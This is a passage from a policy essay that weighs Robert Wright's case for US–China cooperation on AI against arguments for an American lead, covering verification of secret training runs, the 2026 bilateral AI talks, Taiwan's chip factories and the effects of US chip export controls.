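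The claim about 1979 needs correcting. China invaded Vietnam that year and withdrew after about a month. But in 1984 its troops attacked and held hills along the Vietnamese border, and fighting there continued for years. On 14 March 1988 Chinese warships fired on Vietnamese forces at the disputed Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands, killing 64 men and taking the reef. In 2020 Chinese and Indian troops fought hand to hand in the Himalayas, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died.

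Wright would have been right to say that China hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Its smaller fights since then were over disputed borders and a reef, and China didn't try to overthrow a government in any of them, so his contrast with the US still holds.

Even so, past restraint is weak evidence about what a country would do with superintelligence. For most of this period China was too weak to impose anything on distant countries. The hawks' best evidence comes from cases where China was the stronger side. In 2020 it imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, which it had promised a high degree of autonomy until 2047. Hong Kong police have since offered rewards for the arrest of activists living in the West. Also in 2020, China restricted Australian imports after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID. The Chinese embassy then gave journalists a list of fourteen grievances,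 which included unfriendly news reports and a think tank's research. China also reserves the right to take Taiwan by force. It wouldn't count this as invading another country, but doing so would put some 23 million people who now elect their own government under Communist Party rule. Amodei adds that China exports surveillance technology to other autocratic states.

This evidence suggests that a dominant China would take Taiwan and punish foreign critics. It doesn't show a plan to set up communist governments around the world, and Xi Jinping said in 2017 that China would not ask other countries to copy its practice. The threat is smaller than the global dictatorship Amodei fears, but people in Taipei and Canberra could reasonably prefer an American lead because of it.

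Wright's charge of projection has better support than he gives it. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and entertains the idea that autocracy will be unacceptable anywhere once powerful AI exists. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* reports that some people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that the strategy is against America's security interests. When Wright raised the possibility of a superintelligence organising a rebellion in China, the law professor Jack Goldsmith answered that the US wouldn't do it, because a revolutionary China would be a disaster for the world economy. Amodei's proposal to degrade autocracies from the inside might make Chinese officials less sure of that.

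### What Wright would do instead

Rozenshtein, whose Lawfare biography now lists him on Anthropic's staff, thinks hawks may welcome cooperation but that the harder problem is institutional. He asked Wright what institutions could make a deal last and assure each country that the other wasn't exploiting it. He suspected that Wright's answer amounted to a kind of world government.

Wright prefers "global governance" to "world government", which he thinks suggests too much centralisation. He wants to keep decisions as decentralised and democratic as possible, and to centralise them no more than the technology requires, because a world state that turned totalitarian would have no rivals left. The US and China could do a lot of the work between themselves. He is vaguer about what the institutions would look like, and talks more about what would make governments willing to build them.

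On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked Wright to imagine he was president. Wright said he would first get "out of the business of trying to govern other countries". He would return to the spirit of the UN Charter, which forbids countries to attack one another but mostly leaves them to run their own affairs. He would give up sanctions and regime change meant to improve foreign governments, because he thinks they basically never work and often hurt the people they are supposed to help, as decades of sanctions have in Cuba. "Never" is too strong, since sanctions probably helped to end apartheid in South Africa. Wright has a better case on China, where American lectures haven't noticeably changed how the Party governs and, he thinks, have added to the tension.

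Wright also wants Americans to understand how China sees them. US officials describe chip controls and the defence of Taiwan as protective, but he says many Chinese believe they are meant to keep their country down. Nicholas Burns, a former US ambassador to China, criticised Trump for not using a summit in Beijing to raise China's treatment of its neighbours. Wright agrees that China has been heavy-handed, but he thinks the Chinese would have laughed at a complaint about Philippine boats from a country that had just invaded Venezuela.

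One of his examples is weaker. He told Labenz that everyone in China has heard about the listening devices hidden in a Boeing jet that China bought for its leader, and that Americans haven't because their media don't like to amplify such stories. But The Washington Post and the Financial Times broke the story in January 2002, and nobody has publicly established who planted the devices. Still, Labenz follows US–China relations more closely than most people and had never heard the story.

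Wright also warned Goldsmith about the "attribution error", in which people blame circumstances when friends behave badly and call it a pose when enemies behave well. A hawk can therefore dismiss any concession China makes. Knowing about the bias helps, but a government can't tell whether a particular concession is a pose without knowing what the other country is doing.

### Could organic transparency expose a secret training run?

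Wright thinks much of this knowledge could come from what he calls organic transparency, which is what countries learn about each other through trade, science and travel rather than through formal inspection. When scientists have drinks after a conference or businesspeople meet, each side learns something about the work in the other's laboratories. Americans in the Cold War didn't worry that France was secretly preparing something against them, and Wright believes this was partly because so many people travelled and did business between the two countries. Goldsmith objected that the US was also paying for much of its allies' defence, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate.

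If the two governments agreed to stop training larger models, one of them might secretly carry on. Wright calls this the easiest case to verify, because a huge training cluster is "not that hard to spot". But nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is training, so a government could cheat in a building that everyone knows about. Friendly contact between the countries might help expose the cheating, since an engineer might talk, or colleagues abroad might notice that several well-known researchers had stopped coming to conferences.

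Israel's nuclear programme is a useful test because Israel was a friendly country that Americans could visit. In 1960 Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear scientist, came back from a trip there suspecting a large secret project, which turned out to be the reactor at Dimona. American inspectors visited Dimona repeatedly during the 1960s but never found the underground plant for extracting plutonium. Personal contact had led Americans to suspect a secret project, but years of friendly relations and official visits didn't establish what it was.

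A training run may be easier to hide than a reactor, because it needs no exotic material and could be over in months. As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, fewer people will need to know about a training run. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code. A government could also keep the remaining engineers in the country. Organic transparency would probably reassure two countries that were keeping their promises, but it could not be relied on against one that had decided to cheat.

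Wright wants closer contact to supplement formal monitoring, and he says that checks finer than looking for computing clusters will be a huge challenge. Labenz mentioned proposals for chips that would report to a central authority whether they were training a model or running one, though these still need serious engineering. Such chips would do more than conferences to expose a secret training run. China would have to agree to them, however, and trade and travel might make it more willing. Closer contact would also give each side more chances to steal the other's work, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep a lead.

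### Feasibility, and the talks of autumn 2026

Goldsmith admired *The God Test* but told Wright it had made him more pessimistic. He considers the Biological Weapons Convention a failure because the same research has peaceful and military uses, much of it happens in companies and universities, and verification is extremely difficult. He thinks AI would require dozens of agreements at least as hard, eventually among about 190 states, at a time of rising nationalism. Such agreements take decades. He also asked who was supposed to overcome their biases first, and whether Wright had Xi and Trump in mind.

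Wright answered that the convention has no means of enforcement, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for sanctions, is a little more promising. If politicians gain by making people fear other countries, he would look to a grassroots movement to resist them. He thinks a near miss or a modest catastrophe could change minds quickly, and that AI will frighten people more than climate change does because it seems more like a living thing. But he said he wasn't optimistic and was only describing what needs to happen.

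The biggest difficulty for Wright's programme is time. If the critical months come in 2028 or 2029, Chinese and American scientists won't have had long to get to know one another. The programme could be right for the long run and still come too late, so much depends on what two governments that distrust each other can agree on now. Even Amodei, who is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, sees some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, since dictatorships don't want bioterrorist attacks either.

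The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in September that the US and Chinese governments had discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same month, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to create a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

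US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance a dialogue on superintelligence. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements left out who would staff the alert channel and what would happen after an alert. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plans Bessent described included no commitment to slow down.

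Wright can take some encouragement from this, since he told Goldsmith that there had been no systematic dialogue with China on AI only months before they spoke. But the governments got this far while openly competing, without the change in relations that he considers necessary. They have also agreed only on the easy part, because alerts are voluntary, and neither the channel nor the exchange of testing methods would uncover a model the other side had decided to hide.

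## Whether chip controls make the US safer

Five days after Bessent described the coming dialogue on superintelligence, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Bessent's Treasury Department wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Commerce bureau that runs export controls (BIS, 2026). The rule is the latest of the chip controls, the US restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools to make them.

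Chip controls are the best test of Wright's argument because the US has restricted chips in earnest since 2022, while most of what he fears about a race lies in the future. He also makes two fairly definite claims about the results. He thinks the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely, and that they speed up the Chinese industry they are supposed to hold back.

In October 2022 the Biden administration all but banned selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Taipei Times (2025) notes that the ban also covered "human capital", since Americans could no longer help Chinese factories produce such chips. Foreign companies that relied on American technology also had to comply. Officials wanted to deny China the computing power to train and run leading AI models. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the US must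 keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

The first version of the US chip controls restricted chips that had both high computing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, got around the rule by making the H800, which had slower connections, and sold it to China until the US tightened the rule in 2023.

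### Taiwan's factories as a deterrent

Wright gave the fullest account of his Taiwan argument on The Cognitive Revolution in November 2024. Until a few years earlier, China and the West both got their best AI chips from factories in Taiwan run by TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. A war would probably have disabled the factories whoever won, so both sides had a reason to avoid one. Then the US cut off China's access to the chips. China still has its old motives for taking Taiwan, which it considers a renegade province, but it now has less to lose if the factories are wrecked. In his note on the MAIM paper, Wright added that if the US seemed appreciably closer to AGI, disabling the factories could become a Chinese goal in itself.

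"You can't argue with the game theory here," Wright told Labenz, and complained that he never heard the foreign policy establishment discuss it. The only person he had found who had written about it was Paul Triolo, his guest on *Is the Chip War against China Backfiring?* in October 2024.

Wright's claim about where the chips come from is well supported. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, report that TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's most powerful chips in Taiwan. The company began producing advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, but it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, which combines processors and memory into a single unit. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the US can do without Taiwan before 2030.

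He is probably right about what a war would do to the factories, too. They depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, whose engineers help keep them running, so the West could disable them just by withdrawing support. The US might also bomb them in retreat. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal recommended threatening to do so, and Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, later revived the idea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues against making the threat. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls the factories a "hollow prize" because China couldn't replace the supplies they get from the US and its allies.

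It is far less clear that the chips ever did much to deter China. Defense Priorities considers them a weak deterrent because Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it thinks it is about to lose Taiwan for good. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick share Wright's worry about the factories but also expect politics to matter most, because the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on reunification. Wright acknowledged to Labenz that China has many other reasons to hesitate, including "a boatload of sanctions" and an economy already in trouble.

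Wright's argument has some theoretical support. War on the Rocks describes the political scientist Dale Copeland's view that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A government that has already lost access to a product, or expects to lose it soon, has no reason to show restraint to keep it. By that reasoning, the controls began to weaken the deterrent as soon as Beijing expected more of them.

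But China still gets some of what TSMC makes. In 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi launched a phone with a processor that it had designed and TSMC had made using one of its most advanced methods. When Labenz mentioned how many chips go into a car, Wright replied that many of them are low-performance. That is true, but China makes so many cars and phones that it would still miss those chips. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* put China's chip imports from all sources at over $400 billion. Chinese AI companies also kept using Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The November rule would restrict that access and, if Wright is right, weaken the deterrent further.

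The game theory therefore shows the direction of this effect but not its size. Suppose a Chinese leader expects an invasion to do 100 units of harm to China, mostly through dead soldiers, sanctions and the risk of nuclear war, with 3 units coming from the loss of AI chips. The controls would reduce the total to 97. The 3 is a guess, as anyone's figure would be, and a leader who thought AI would decide the next century might put it at 30.

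Defenders of the controls think they make Taiwan safer overall. In January 2026, after President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* argued against the sales. Its main reason for the US to keep its lead in AI was deterrence, at a time when China was menacing Taiwan and Japan. If better AI makes an army more effective, a China short of chips is less likely to win a war and so less likely to start one. Wright's argument implies instead that selling the H200 would make Taiwan a little safer, though nobody has measured either effect.

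### The factories as a target

Wright's suggestion that China might deliberately attack Taiwan's chip factories has since gained support. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American dependence on Taiwan gives Beijing a "shrinking window of opportunity". Once plants in Arizona can meet more of America's needs, destroying Taiwan's will achieve less, so a government that wanted to slow American AI this way would have to act before then. They add that Xi has told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, around the time many people in Silicon Valley expected AGI.

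The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has asked why TSMC would still be there if Chinese leaders believed what Western AI executives believe about AGI. His answer, which Labenz passed on to Wright, was that they don't believe it in their gut. The US Commerce Department's language isn't helping to keep them calm. Its November announcement referred to "super intelligence (SI) chips", whereas earlier rules referred to advanced computing.

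An attack on the factories would also be slow to stop a rival, because it would cut off the supply of new chips but leave those already in American data centres running. The attack would come too late if superintelligence were only months away, and if it were decades away, China would have little reason to take the risk. The danger is greatest if Beijing expects a decisive American breakthrough in a few years.

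Records of how Chinese leaders weigh chips against the other consequences of war would settle the question, but outsiders are unlikely to see them. Chinese military writings and exercises might show whether commanders plan to spare Taiwan's chip factories or strike them. It would also help to know whether Chinese pressure on Taiwan rises when the US tightens the controls and eases when it relaxes them. China has not invaded since 2022, but this proves little, because everyone agrees that an invasion would do China great harm in other ways. The risk Wright has identified is real but probably small, though even a small increase in the chance of war between nuclear powers is a lot to accept for a lead of a few months.

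### Did the controls help China's chipmakers?

Wright also claims that the controls defeat their own purpose. He told Labenz that they had led China to speed up its own chipmaking, and the phone company Huawei had already provided an apparent example. In August 2023, less than a year after the rules came in, it launched the Mate 60, with a 7-nanometre chip of a kind the US had hoped to keep out of China's reach. Taipei Times reports that China can make such chips on older machines, at a higher cost.

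However, China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It had aimed to make 40% of its chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, and CFR reports that it had reached only about 16%. The controls did not start this effort, but they did give Chinese chipmakers more customers, because Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best Nvidia chips had to consider Huawei's. Nvidia also makes this argument, and has an obvious interest in doing so.

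The ban on chipmaking machines is meant to stop Chinese chipmakers from supplying those customers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War export controls, cites reports of equipment shortages, bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips in China. Asia Times attributes China's failure to match American chip supplies largely to the equipment restrictions. The evidence so far is that China is trying harder to make chips but still producing too few.

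Amodei concedes much of Wright's point about the long run. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he said China would probably catch up in chips over ten to fifteen years. But he expected the critical period for AI in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, which made the later date "almost irrelevant". If he is wrong about the timing, the US will have helped to create a rival chip industry and given up its leverage over China before the years that mattered. Labenz had heard the worry about leverage at the Berkeley conference from people who otherwise wanted to hold China down.

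### What DeepSeek showed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Reports that DeepSeek had spent only about $6 million on training helped set off a crash in American technology shares. In *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China*, Wright (2025) wrote that R1 "highlights a fundamental flaw" in the chip controls. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* called it reasonable to trace DeepSeek's efficiency to the chip ban, since companies that can buy more chips have less need to economise.

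Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, told ChinaTalk that people had misread the event. The cost of reaching a given level of AI had already been falling about fourfold a year, and he thought R1 fit that trend. He also cited an outside estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips. Some 10,000 were H100s, which it must have smuggled in or obtained through a company abroad, and others were H800s from before the US closed the loophole. He thought the controls could never have stopped a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, but could stop it from getting a million, because purchases worth tens of billions of dollars are hard to hide.

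This is a good reply in the case of R1. R1 was trained partly on chips that Nvidia sold legally, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese companies would fare under controls that worked. American companies could also adopt DeepSeek's methods and use them on far more chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has called the shortage of advanced chips its biggest problem, and the company later delayed a model for lack of computing power, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick.

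The period after R1 is harder for Amodei to explain. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, had shrunk to two or three months while the US was tightening the controls. This undercuts one of the main reasons for the controls, though it doesn't prove that they caused the gap to shrink, and it might have shrunk faster without them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the "But China" argument against regulation was "absolutely correct", and he was counting on the controls to create a lead that the US could partly use for safety. He imagined using six months of a two-year lead, which the US can't do if it is only three months ahead.

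### The rules of autumn 2026

Chinese companies had kept up partly by getting round the controls. They rented chips abroad and trained their models on the answers of more capable ones, a method called distillation. Both became harder in 2026. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had also improved their defences against distillation.

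The first reports suggest that these restrictions hurt Chinese AI companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed people who say that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date partly because of the defences against distillation. The new rule could delay the model into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same problems.

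Moonshot's figure is a forecast about a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened, and American companies have caused more of Z.AI's delay so far than chip controls have. Z.AI has also responded as Wright would predict, by releasing GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The model has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it has a new design that lets it match models around three or four times its size.

China is also restricting its own exports. In 2025, as US technology controls widened, it limited sales of rare earth metals and magnets, which American manufacturers need. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include models trained on sensitive national data, agents used in defence, and designs for AI chips built in layers. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export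 Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. The proposal came a month before the American rule, so it can't have been a response to that rule. The draft is also looser in one respect, because foreigners could still use Chinese models through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Even so, China presumably thinks its chip designs are worth copying, since it wants to restrict their export.

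The next year or two should provide better evidence on the backfire claim than R1 did. If Moonshot's releases slow down and the gap between American and Chinese models widens, the controls are working within Amodei's timetable. If Chinese companies keep up their pace on Huawei chips, Wright will have been right even in the short run. Researchers will have to separate the rule's effect from that of the defences against distillation. They could do this by comparing companies that relied on rented chips with companies that had enough of their own. They will also have to keep watching into the 2030s, because the controls could slow Chinese AI now and still leave China with a chip industry that the US can no longer restrict.
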